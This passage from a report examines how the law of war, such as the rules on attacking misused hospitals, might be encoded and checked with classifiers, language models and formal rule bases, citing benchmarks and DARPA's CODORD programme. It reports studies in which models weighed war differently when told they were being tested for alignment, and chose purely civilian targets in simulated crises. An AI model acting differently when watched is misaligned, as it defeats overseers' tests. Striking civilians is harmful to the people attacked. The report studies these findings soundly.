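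### Training a classifier

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Given enough past attacks that lawyers have marked as excessive or not, it could estimate, say, a 70% probability that lawyers would accept tonight's attack on the depot. It can consider dozens of details in a fraction of a second. *Machina Pauliana* traces the idea of combining such a component with rules to Split-Up, a 1995 system for Australian family law that used rules for some subtasks and a neural network for others.

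A commander who receives only a probability loses a reason that someone could dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects that the law of war demands qualitative judgement and that replacing it with statistical inference erodes people's capacity to apply the law. It predicts that civilian protection will gradually weaken if states treat probabilities as legal assessments. A busy commander could easily read "70%" as "lawful". The people who labelled the examples and the person who set the cut-off have then made the legal choice, though none of them has seen the depot.

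The labels are also a weaker target than labels for physical objects. Someone can check whether an object is a tank, but Statman and colleagues point out that no empirical test can establish whether a value judgement is true, which is why they measured agreement instead. A system tuned to the officers' median for the headquarters would reject a plan expected to kill 100 civilians, while one tuned to the academics' answers would accept it. Both systems could score very well against their own panels, but neither score would show that the system had the law right.

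Anyone tuning a system to a target answer should therefore record who was on the panel that supplied it and how much they disagreed, and have the system report that disagreement along with its estimate. Choosing the panel is a policy decision, so a government should make it openly, though in practice a company may make it instead. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, describe the dispute that began in February 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic as a confrontation over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for AI in warfare.

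### Deeks's first steps

Deeks (2020), in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, suggests leaving the legal test itself out of the classifier. Deeks, a law professor, accepts that abstract, context-dependent concepts such as proportionality are very difficult to translate directly into code. Tax software works because tax rules suit it. Other algorithms only inform a legal decision, as when a judge considers a prediction of how dangerous a defendant is before deciding on bail. Deeks thinks armed forces can build tools of this second sort, and summarizes the procedure in a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute:

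1. Lawyers and programmers identify the rules that govern the operation and the facts that matter most under them. For deciding whether to detain someone as an imperative threat to security, these might include hostile acts, age, past detentions, links to armed groups and communications networks.
2. Programmers build those features into an algorithm and train it on past cases. They can keep its task narrow and have it show only recommendations in which it has high confidence.
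3. The algorithm makes a prediction and states its confidence. A military lawyer then decides whether the person or object meets the legal test, and advises the commander.

For the depot, such a tool could predict how many residents will be home at midnight or how likely the enemy is to move the shells before morning. People can later check those predictions. The lawyer and the commander would still have to judge what is "excessive" and what is "feasible", but with better estimates.

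Deeks expects several obstacles. Training needs a lot of good data, hackers may interfere, and the systems need frequent retesting. Finding the right features takes trial and error. Lawyers have to learn what algorithms can do, and programmers have to learn how armed forces make legal decisions under pressure. Deeks's list of features for detention also includes tribal relationships, so a system trained on an army's past detentions could learn to treat tribal membership as evidence of a threat. Human Rights Watch warns about this sort of amplified discrimination.

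Building the tool might be useful even if it turned out to be mediocre, because officials would have to agree on which law applies and say what drives their decisions in order to choose features. Agencies outside the Pentagon could take part in this before any operation begins. Deeks thinks it prudent to keep lawyers involved, at least until war becomes "hyperwar", too fast for people to follow.

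### Measuring language models

Language models can already give an opinion on the depot without special training. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and measured how often their plans complied with the law of war. Compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The models tested date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

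To score the plans, language models applied checklists that three experts in military law had written for proportionality and other principles. In a trial on 27 scenarios, five models matched the human experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time with the checklists and 71.1% without them. The models also condemned 6.2% of the lawful plans with the checklists and 20.0% without them. So models are much better at applying a reading of "excessive" that someone has spelled out than at supplying their own. The spread in Statman and colleagues' results suggests that a different panel of experts might not have written the same checklist.

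*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises to measure how much civilian harm three older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) tolerate when they choose the targets themselves. Each civilian or mixed-use target had a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, such as 30 for a railway station. All three models sometimes chose purely civilian targets, which the law forbids whatever the military advantage. Gemini averaged 0.90 of these strikes per simulation and Llama averaged 3.47. Across strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets, the expected deaths per strike rose from about 17 in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. The study assigned no value to military advantage, so it can't show which strikes on mixed-use targets were disproportionate, but it suggests that a model's tolerance for civilian deaths can change during a crisis.

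A model's weighing can also shift with the wording of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. This is a different legal question from proportionality in an attack, but it also involves weighing civilian deaths against military gains. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success was the largest factor for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims were the largest for 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. A developer who tests how a model weighs the 25 residents against the depot, using a prompt that mentions the test, could therefore get a different weighing from the one a staff officer gets with a prompt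 that doesn't.

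## Using language models to do the translation

An army that doesn't want a language model to decide whether 25 deaths are excessive could still use one for the slower job of turning a manual into rules, as long as people check the drafts.

### What encoding costs by hand

Horner and colleagues base their rate of four to five pages a day on anecdotes from people on large encoding projects, who also report serious burnout. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues had participants encode fragments of legal text and test the rules on example scenarios. Horner and colleagues cite a version of that work as confirming the rate.

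At that rate, one coder would need 240 to 300 working days for the roughly 1,200 pages of the American law-of-war manual. It could take less time, because much of the manual is explanation that never becomes a rule. It could also take much longer. Fariba Sadri spent two months on 50 pages of the British Nationality Act, or little more than a page a day, and at that pace the manual would take over four years.

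In slides for DARPA's CODORD programme, Grosof estimates that each assertion (one rule or fact) costs $100 to $10,000, including debugging, and takes days to months to finish. The cost depends mostly on how complex the logic is. If the manual yielded just two rules a page, its 2,400 rules would cost between $240,000 and $24 million, nearly all of it spent before the first useful answer. Once the rules exist, Grosof estimates that each further answer costs about a millionth of what a person's answer costs.

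### From legal text to draft rules

Horner and colleagues had language models draft rules from the complaint-handling part of the Australian telecommunications code. The work has three steps:

1. **Segmentation.** One model, DeepSeek-R1, cuts the text into snippets. An article of the code can run to five pages, and a model that gets so much text at once tends to overlook details. Lists of more than two items become separate snippets, and shorter lists stay whole.
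2. **Extraction of predicates.** The prompt tells the model to define its predicates before it writes any rules, and to keep each one simple.
3. **Rule generation.** The model works out the if-then structure, chooses between [O], [P] and [F], and writes the rules in a fixed XML format. The prompt includes three worked examples.

Splitting the text in the wrong place in the first step can cause errors that no later step corrects. Article 19, on civilian hospitals, covers misuse in one sentence, and the next sentence requires the attacker to give a warning. If the two sentences end up in different snippets, the model that writes the exception for misuse won't have the warning requirement in its input.

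Working on one snippet at a time also makes it hard to keep the vocabulary consistent. The human-written reference encoding used 69 predicates for the test passages, but OpenAI's o4-mini produced 96. Where the reference had a single predicate for complaints that a company can resolve within 15 days, models generated a new name in almost every snippet. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of the names already used, the models reused them, but often where they didn't belong.

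Splitting the work between two models, one to extract the predicates and another to write the rules, did worse than using the best single model. Changing the second model made little difference, so most of the errors probably came from extracting the predicates.

Horner and colleagues suggest two additions to the process. Before the rules are written, a model could look at groups of similar predicates and decide which to merge. Afterward, a refinement step could make sure cross-references between paragraphs connect properly.

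Their experiments left out the superiority relation because the code gave them few examples of it, but military texts have far more. Without its four priorities, the rule base for hospitals would still forbid an attack when there is no misuse. In the other three cases (shells without a warning, shells after an ignored warning, and fire from the building), the opposing rules would block each other and the engine would derive nothing. A knowledge engineer would have to add every priority by hand.

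### Six checks and a score

Horner and colleagues grade the drafts with six questions. The first concerns the whole snippet, and the other five apply to each rule.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Do the rules cover everything in the snippet? |
| 2. Syntax | Is the rule well formed and not redundant? |
| 3. Meaning | Does the rule follow from the text? |
| 4. Type of norm | Are [O], [P], [F] and the negations right? |
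| 5. Premises | Does the rule have the right conditions, with none missing and none to spare? |
| 6. Names | Are the predicate names clear, and the same as in other rules where they should be? |

A rule that fails one check automatically fails all the later ones. The success score of a snippet is:

```
S = m × average over its rules of (checks 2 to 6 passed ÷ 5)

m = 1 if the snippet is complete, 0.5 if it is not
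```

Suppose a model turns the passage on hospitals into three rules. The first passes every check and gets 5/5. The second has an unnecessary premise, `has_patients(x)`, so it fails checks 5 and 6 and gets 3/5. The third changes the permission to attack a misused hospital into an obligation, so it fails checks 4, 5 and 6 and gets 2/5.

```
S = 1 × (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3  =  0.67
```

If the model also left out the warning, m would be 0.5 and the score would fall to 0.33.

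The score is useful for comparing prompts, but it is too generous for deciding whether a rule base is fit to use. The third rule requires soldiers to attack a hospital but still scores 0.4. Horner and colleagues also report a stricter version, which gives a snippet 1 if it is perfect and 0 otherwise. Under that version, the example scores 0 with or without the warning.

### Results by model

The test passages contained 22 snippets, and the reference encoding has 52 rules for them. In the table, a generated rule counts as a match only if its premises and conclusion mean the same as those of a reference rule. Precision is the share of the model's rules that match, and recall is the share of the 52 reference rules that the model found.

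| Method | Model | Rules written | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| One snippet at a time | o4-mini | 51 | 30 | 59% | 58% |
| One snippet at a time | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 66% | 60% |
| One snippet at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| All snippets at once | o4-mini | 47 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| All snippets at once | DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 23 | 74% | 44% |
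| All snippets at once | GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| Extra training on 44 other snippets | GPT-4o (best version) | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| Two models in sequence | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

Even the best runs failed to match 16 of the 52 reference rules. Someone using such a draft would save some typing but would still have to read the whole code closely to find what was missing.

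The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each reference rule can match only one generated rule. For one snippet, the reference has three rules, while the models typically wrote six rules that were more detailed, and the extra rules counted as errors. The reference also omits the code's duty to explain the company's priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment, so models that correctly included this duty lost points.

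In every experiment, the models put the right deontic mark on every predicate that needed one. But the test was small, covering one section of one code, and most provisions in that section state what a supplier "must" do. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a project starting now would probably miss fewer rules than these figures suggest.

### DARPA's CODORD programme

CODORD is the main American attempt to make this kind of translation practical for military use. Its solicitation, which lists Grosof as programme manager, calls for software that translates a sentence or short passage of English into one or a few expressions in a logical language. People then revise the result by editing the logic or by rewording the English and running the software again. Further automation of the revision is out of scope. Each team can receive up to $2 million over two twelve-month phases,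 planned to start on 10 February 2025.

The teams don't grade their own work. A separate evaluation team learns each tool from its documentation, uses it to encode test problems, and encodes the same problems by hand. It then runs focal queries, questions with an agreed right answer, on both rule bases. The problems cover at least three areas, which may include autonomy, international agreements and operational planning. The solicitation sets these targets:

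| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to focal queries | At most three times the manual rate | No more than the manual rate |
| Share of the final logic sentences that the software generated from English | 40% | 80% |
| Total labour, including revision | At most twice the manual time | No more than the manual time |

If a rule base written by hand gets one query in a hundred wrong, a tool in the first phase may get three wrong. (The slides had looser targets for labour, of four times and then twice the manual time, but they defer to the solicitation.)

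A tool could meet every target without saving any labour. DARPA describes its goal as showing that the approach is feasible. Manual encoding needs someone with years of training in logic, so the more immediate benefit of a good tool would be that a military lawyer could do much of the work in English.

The tests are also small. According to the slides, the plan is to use 10 to 30 if-then sentences at the end of the first phase and 30 to 100 in the final evaluation, not counting simple facts and background rules. That is equivalent to a few pages of a manual, so the tests will include few conflicts between distant chapters. The original schedule put the final evaluation in the autumn of 2026, and the teams' last reports are due in February 2027.

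### LEGEND

A working tool of this kind is still largely an editor with a language model attached. SIFT's *LEGEND User Guide* (2025) describes a web application from an American research company that helps people write rules in Ergo, the language of the ErgoAI software. A session goes as follows:

1. The user uploads background files with existing definitions and facts.
2. The user pastes in an English sentence.
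3. LEGEND sends the sentence and relevant background to a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and displays the model's reasoning and a proposed rule.
4. The user accepts the rule, edits it, or rewords the sentence and tries again.
5. The user runs stored queries to see whether the new rule has the desired effect.

The last step matters most for a rule base with exceptions, because a new rule can change answers that used to be right. After adding r12, the rule on returning fire from a hospital, a user can rerun the stored queries about the mortar shells in the basement to check whether their answers have changed.

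The guide, dated 24 October 2025, describes several limits of the tool. LEGEND can write rules only in a simplified dialect of the language. It has a separate editor for facts about particular people and things, but users must enter the details themselves because automatic entry from text was not reliable enough to release. SIFT could not get the model to write strong prohibitions in the required form, so the software adds helper rules that convert them. All background files must go into a single module, which would make it awkward to keep British and American readings of a treaty separate. Unfinished work may also disappear when a user saves and restarts a session.

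SIFT advises users to pick out the relevant statements from a text in advance and rephrase them if necessary. People therefore still have to decide which sentences are norms and which are explanation or advice, and that is a large part of the work in a 1,200-page manual.

### PolicyKG

Language models can already translate a whole rulebook quickly and cheaply. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) processed five policy documents, 81 pages in total, from the Asian Institute of Technology, a university in Thailand. This would take a human coder 16 to 20 days. The whole run took 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card with Mistral 7B, a small, freely available model.

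The model first labels each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule. It then writes a logical formula for each norm, and a fixed program converts the formulas into SHACL, a standard language for checking data. The system records some exceptions but can't yet use them in defeasible reasoning.

The model identified the type of norm correctly for 86.9% of the 443 norms. The baseline was high, because 308 of the norms were obligations and a program that labelled everything an obligation would have scored 69.5%. The model was weak on permissions, recognizing 49 of the 75 (a recall of 65.3%) and labelling another 22 as obligations. A much simpler classifier based on word counts reached 90.3%, but it had to be trained on labelled sentences from the same rulebook.

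The model failed to produce a usable formula for about a fifth of the norms, so the system had to translate those directly from English into SHACL. Most of them were long compound sentences or contained bulleted lists, both of which are common in treaties and military manuals.

On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the results were far worse. The F1 score for permissions, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.784 to 0.038. Kaewsawee and colleagues trace this to the phrase "shall be entitled to", which grants permission in leases. The model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

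The same phrase occurs in Article 35 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which says that foreign civilians who want to leave a country at war "shall be entitled to do so" unless their departure is contrary to that country's national interests. A model that made the same mistake would turn this right into a duty to leave, and a government could cite the resulting rule to expel the civilians.

PolicyKG kept its vocabulary more consistent. In a test on 15 rules from the European Union's data protection law, the share of exactly right names rose from 1 in 15 to 11 in 15 when the system had to choose from a fixed list. Horner and colleagues had found that a list of names did more harm than good. The results may differ because PolicyKG first lets the model write its formula freely and only then matches the names to the list.

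*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) restricts the model still further. The model only fills in a small template, and a compiler that doesn't use a language model turns the template into a policy on who may access what. The policy always has the right form, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly.

Drafting with these systems costs almost nothing. Kaewsawee and colleagues estimate that their whole run would cost $8.78 with GPT-4o, or about two cents per norm, while DARPA's lowest estimate for a debugged assertion is $100. So a project that uses a language model will spend most of its money on finding and correcting errors. Automatic checks may not help much. According to the paper on access control, an earlier system's tests caught only 9.2% of the errors its developers had planted.

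### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model does better by answering a legal question directly or by writing a program that answers it. In each task, the model gets the relevant rules and the facts of a case. Of the 6,232 tasks, 5,314 concern American state housing law, and the rest concern federal tax, airline baggage fees and immigration appeals. DARPA's CODORD programme paid for part of the work.

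The models answered in three ways. In the first, they gave an answer directly. In the second, they wrote a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts, and a Prolog engine ran it. The third was the same as the second, except that the prompt included examples of such programs. The eight general-purpose models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

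The table gives the best result of any model on the hardest tasks in each area. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores from 0 to 100, which average the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

| Task | Best direct answer | Best with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
| Baggage fees | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
| Yes-or-no questions on tax | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
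| Immigration appeals | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

Using Prolog did clearly better than answering directly only on baggage fees, where the task is to apply a fixed price list and add up the charges. Even that advantage depended on the examples, and o3 got 18.5% without them. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 15 points either way for the tax owed. The table also slightly favours Prolog, since each model had two ways of using it and only one of answering directly.

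Many of the failed programs ran normally but produced a wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of these errors came from applying the wrong rule. When calculating tax owed, the models often chose the right rule but entered a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status. A Prolog engine can't detect either mistake. When a program failed to run, the user at least knew that there was no answer, a warning that rarely came with direct answers.

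Extra training helped unevenly. It raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 15.9% to as much as 60.4% on baggage fees when the model had examples, but the score on the tax owed stayed below 10%.

These results are a good argument against using generated rules that nobody has checked, but a weaker one against formal rules in general, because the models had to encode the law again for every case. An armed force would encode a treaty once, have lawyers review the rules, and then use them for thousands of questions. The original tax dataset included an encoding of the statute, but Dou and colleagues left the encoding out to make the test more realistic.

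In a later study, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up provisions as needed instead of relying on one long prompt. This raised the best results on the benchmark's hard tasks, but weaker models often did worse on calculations while using far more computation. *FOCUS* (2026) also treats the benchmark as a test for agents, which can search the statutes and run their own Python code. With these tools, a model can read the law and write a short program only for the arithmetic, so the choice between reading and programming is less sharp.

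### Are formal rules still worth writing?

*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes putting a policy's text into the prompt, which it calls "policy-as-prompt", as the dominant approach when language models judge cases against a policy. If a model can read Article 19 and answer a question about a hospital, a year of encoding may look like wasted effort.

Having a language model read the legal text directly has two advantages. Nobody has to invent predicates, so no condition can be lost in translating the text into formal rules. When the Pentagon revises its manual, users can switch to the new text the same day.

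Models also follow clear rules very well. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on when an AI agent should act, ask first or refuse. When the prompt stated the rules explicitly, the models followed them with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100%. They did much worse when the instructions left it unclear what the agent was allowed to do. A soldier's card with ten plain commands resembles the clear case, but a 1,200-page manual with exceptions chapters away from the rules they limit is much harder, because the model first has to find everything that applies.

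The main argument for formal rules used to be accuracy. In the solicitation, Grosof calls language models "fundamentally limited" in how much assurance their reasoning can offer, citing research from 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, so this argument has weakened and will probably keep weakening.

Repeatability is a better argument for formal rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's guidelines into logical formulas and uses them to review confidentiality agreements. On five real contracts and 95 guidelines, the system found substantially more violations than a model prompted with the policy text, and its decisions hardly changed between runs. A language model still extracted the facts from each contract, so the formal rules removed only one source of variation. A targeting system would have the same weakness if a model decided whether `harmful_use(x)`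 was true.

Formal rules also let someone take responsibility for an interpretation in advance. Lawyers disagree about whether troops under fire from a hospital must give a warning before they shoot back. A government can settle the question for its own forces by approving or deleting r12. If a model reads the treaty anew each time, it may give different answers, none of which an official has approved. A government could put its position in the prompt, but it would have to do the same for every disputed point, which would amount to writing most of a rule base in English.

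Almost all the test results here come from civilian law and policy: telephone complaints, university regulations, tax, baggage, housing, immigration and confidentiality agreements. They show fairly well what kinds of mistakes models make, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would make them on the law of war, which relies more heavily on exceptions and permissions and has sources that disagree with one another.

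On this evidence, formal rules are worth writing for a limited core of the law, especially the prohibitions and exceptions that a machine has to apply consistently. A model that reads the text and cites the paragraph is probably good enough for a staff officer with a question about an obscure section of the manual. Where formal rules exist, running both methods takes little extra work, and a disagreement between them can help a lawyer find a mistake, such as a misnamed predicate in r11.

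## Testing whether the rules say what the text says

Whether a person or a language model drafted the rules, someone has to test them before anyone relies on an answer. There are three separate questions:

1. Does the program run?
2. Does each conclusion follow from the rules?
3. Do the rules mean what the text means?

Take r11, which forbids attacking a misused hospital as long as no warning has gone unheeded, and suppose the engineer forgets the negation sign:

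```
correct:   medical_unit(x), harmful_use(x), ¬warning_unheeded(x)  ⇒  [F] attack(x)
mistyped:  medical_unit(x), harmful_use(x), warning_unheeded(x)   ⇒  [F] attack(x)
```

The program still runs. If there are mortar shells in the basement and no warning has been given, the mistyped rule doesn't apply, so r10 defeats r9 and the engine derives `[P] attack(h)`. If the hospital has ignored a warning, the mistyped rule applies and the engine derives that the attack is forbidden. Each answer is the opposite of the correct one. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a derivation, would accept both because both follow from the rules, so a machine-checked proof settles only the second question.

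Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, similarly distinguish validating code, which means checking its form, from aligning it with the law. They warn that tidying a rule's syntax can accidentally change its meaning. To show the harm that legal errors in code can do, they cite "robodebt", an Australian system that automatically matched data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The government wrongly claimed hundreds of thousands of debts, and the class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion.

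In Australia, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they don't advise the people coding it in advance. An army can't get an authoritative reading of a treaty in advance either, so in practice its testers have to compare the formal rules with an interpretation that its own government's lawyers have approved.

### Queries with agreed answers

The most direct test is a set of focal queries whose right answers lawyers agree on before they see the engine's output. The four hospital cases (no misuse, shells without a warning, shells after an ignored warning, and fire from the building) would make a small set, and the mistyped r11 fails two of them.

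It helps if the people who choose the queries didn't write the rules. In the CODORD programme, the evaluation team picks the subject areas, according to DARPA's *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2024). This stops a developer from picking topics that suit its tool.

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a rule base is accurate. If it answers 100 randomly chosen queries without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row, and the limit would apply only to cases like those in the test.

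The team should also record which rules the queries use. The hospital example has eighteen rules, c1 to c11 and r9 to r15. Six of the rules (c1, c6, c7, c8, c11 and r15) never apply in the four cases, so the rule on patients' rifles, for example, could be wrong and every answer would still be right.

Pairs of nearly identical scenarios make the test more demanding. Some pairs differ in a fact that should change the answer, and others in a fact that shouldn't.

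| Starting case | Change | Right answer before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shells in the basement, warning ignored | The weapons are rifles taken from patients | [P], then [F] |
| Shells in the basement, warning ignored | The time limit hasn't run out yet | [P], then [F] |
| Shells in the basement, warning ignored | There are also patients' rifles in a cupboard | [P] both times |
| Hospital without misuse | It is an ambulance instead | [F] both times |

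The third pair would catch a mistake in the choice of predicates. If `storing_weapons` and `small_arms_of_patients` described the building instead of a particular act, the rifles in the cupboard would trigger c6, and the engine would conclude that the shells were harmless too.

Rules with numeric limits need test scenarios with values near those limits. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* (Russ, 2003) describes a program that learns rules from examples. Under one reference rule, hard-surfaced roads at least 4 metres wide can support the movement of military forces. The program's first version of the rule also required the road to be no more than 6 metres wide, because none of the example roads was wider. The learned rule fitted every example, so only a test with a wider road would have exposed the extra condition.

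### Searching for contradictions and unused rules

A program can find some faults in a rule base without correct answers to compare against. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) cites principles by Landauer for judging rule bases, including consistency, completeness and the absence of redundancy.

An unresolved conflict usually appears as a missing answer, so the search should list every pair of rules that can apply together, have opposite conclusions and have no priority between them. It should also look for cycles in the superiority relation.

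Rules that can never affect an answer are another warning sign. Some have a premise that nothing supplies, like the misnamed `harmful_act(x)`. Others have premises that can't all be true, such as a rule for a person who is both a civilian and a member of the armed forces. Still others can apply, but a stronger rule always defeats them.

The mistyped r11 would pass all of these checks. It conflicts with r10 but has priority over it, and c10 can supply its premise.

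### Proving a property of a code

Scenarios test one case at a time, whereas a prover can show that something holds in every case the rules allow. The codes for Furbach and colleagues' two hospital robots are a small example. The best outcome is that robot 1 doesn't end a patient's life support and robot 2 doesn't delay pain medication. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, give a short version of the proof. The four codes are:

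| Code | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Best outcome guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No rule | No |
| J* | Must end life support | Must delay medication | No |
| O | No rule | Must not delay medication | No |
| O* | Must not end life support | Must not delay medication | Yes |

To test O*, they assume the opposite of what they want to prove, namely that some ideal situation lacks the best outcome:

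```
N ∧ O* ∧ P ¬best
```

Here N contains the definitions of the codes and the ranking of outcomes. The proof is short enough to follow by hand:

1. Under O*, neither robot acts in any ideal situation.
2. According to the ranking, if neither robot acts, the outcome is the best one.
3. So every ideal situation has the best outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem prover Hyper found the contradiction in about 2.6 seconds. Under the other three codes, there is no contradiction.

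The proof covers only ideal situations, in which both robots obey the code, so it doesn't show that a real robot will obey. It also takes the ranking of outcomes as given. If a patient has refused further life support, ending it may be right, but the formulas rank that outcome as bad in every case. Hyper can't detect this problem, because it is a question about what the code should mean.

The same method would work for the hospital rules, provided that the engineer states the property carefully. The engineer could check that the engine always forbids an attack without warning unless the unit is under fire. If someone deleted the priority r11 > r10, the engine would derive neither a permission nor a prohibition, and the check would fail. A weaker property, that the engine never permits such an attack, would still hold and so would not expose the missing priority.

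### Translating the rules back into English

A lawyer who can't read formulas can check an English version. The mistyped r11 becomes "If someone is misusing a medical unit and a warning has gone unheeded, it is forbidden to attack the unit", and a lawyer with Article 19 at hand should notice the mistake immediately. A fixed template should produce the sentence, because a language model might correct the error while translating, and the lawyer would then approve a sentence that doesn't match the rule.

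This check depends on careful reading. Matthews (2004), in *KRAKEN*, describes a tool that let military experts write formal rules and queries, which it then displayed in English. One expert labelled a query as a search for high ground more than 0.25 and at most 18 kilometres from an avenue of approach. The tool's English version specified ground where "18 kilometers are less than or equal to DISTANCE", which means at least 18 kilometres away. Either the query or its translation had the comparison backwards. Matthews calls such translations clumsy but intelligible and doesn't mention the discrepancy.

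Translation back into English also misses some faults. If `harmful_use(x)` and `harmful_act(x)` have the same English description, the translated sentence will read perfectly even though the rule can never apply. A lawyer reading the rules one by one also can't spot a missing rule, so it is better to start from each passage of the source and look for its rules.

### Having two teams encode the same text

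If two teams encode a passage independently, their disagreements show where someone has misread it or where the text has more than one reading. Witt and colleagues tried this with three legally trained research assistants, who encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic.

In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the main predicates, then separately encoded three other sections. They had up to 7.5 hours each week for encoding. Afterwards, the researchers standardized the files' spelling and tense, removed words such as "the", and repaired rules that wouldn't run.

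In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) repeated the experiment with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. They taught the students fixed patterns for building predicates, such as subject, verb and object. The students encoded three sections while the researchers monitored them, then five on their own. The researchers also matched by hand any predicates and rules that were worded differently but meant the same thing.

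| Experiment | Condition | Same predicates (after clean-up or matching) | Same rules (after clean-up or matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues | Alone | 4.3% (39.6%) | 0% (16.9%) |
| Witt and colleagues | After agreeing on names | 57.6% (84.9%) | 1.0% (38.7%) |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | Monitored | 88.9% (97.5%) | 86.7% (97.3%) |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues | Independent | 46.8% (58.2%) | 18.1% (37.5%) |

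The monitored students agreed on almost everything, but the same researchers guided both groups, so their agreement may partly reflect that guidance. The result from the groups that worked independently is more relevant to a large project. Those groups matched on only 27 of 72 rules, even after the researchers allowed for differences in wording. Both experiments were small, and the conditions used different sections, some of which may have been easier to encode.

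Witt and colleagues' coders differed for several reasons. One used a single predicate for "research or study", while another used eight for the same provisions. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the version with eight predicates was closer to the law. Where the Act lists matters that "shall" be considered, one of the three coders did not mark the obligation.

Other differences were only a matter of style. "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two without changing the engine's answers. But some differences that look stylistic can change the result. The Act gives owners of certain works, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over commercial rental. One coder made "not a computer program" a premise, and another wrote a separate exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound. In defeasible deontic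 logic, though, if nobody has entered whether the work is a program, the first rule derives nothing, while the second grants the right.

Comparing the text of two teams' encodings can exaggerate a disagreement or hide one. A better test is to run both encodings on the same scenarios and compare the answers. This won't reveal mistakes that both teams make, which are more likely if they had the same training or started from the same summary of the law.

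### Military experts who write their own rules

Another way to reduce misreadings is to have the officers write the rules. In *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues (2003) ran a large experiment on tools that let military experts with no training in logic do this. The rules were for criticizing courses of action, which meant judging whether a plan was sound, not whether it was lawful. They assessed both how well the rules performed and how well the experts had represented their knowledge. The second measure matters because a badly built rule can still give the right answer in the cases tested.

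The experts using KRAKEN wrote few rules. Citing that study, Russ reports about five to seven rules per expert. Matthews counts ten rules by two experts in five days. This was still an improvement on the year before, when four experts in a molecular biology evaluation wrote three mediocre rules in several weeks.

SHAKEN, another tool from the same DARPA programme, let users draw diagrams that the software turned into logic. In *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis*, Barker, Blythe and colleagues (2003) tested it with two retired Army officers over 15 days, including a week of training. The officers wrote 60 rules and special cases, such as that a supporting attack should come before the main attack. They also criticized the plans by hand for comparison.

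The officers then graded the system's output from −2 to +2. For one plan, they graded 16 aspects, such as risk and use of terrain:

| Grade | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aspects | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Eleven of the 16 grades were positive, but the officers were grading the results of their own rules, which they had revised to bring the output closer to their manual critiques. They had the most trouble turning words such as "flank" and "sufficient force" into distances and quantities. One officer meant to enter that not attacking a city is good, but entered that attacking somewhere other than a city is good. The two sound alike, but the rule as entered gives no credit to a plan with no attacks.

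A second expert may not help much in finding such mistakes. Matthews notes that it can be hard for one expert to tell whether another's version is wrong or just harmlessly different.

### How small errors add up

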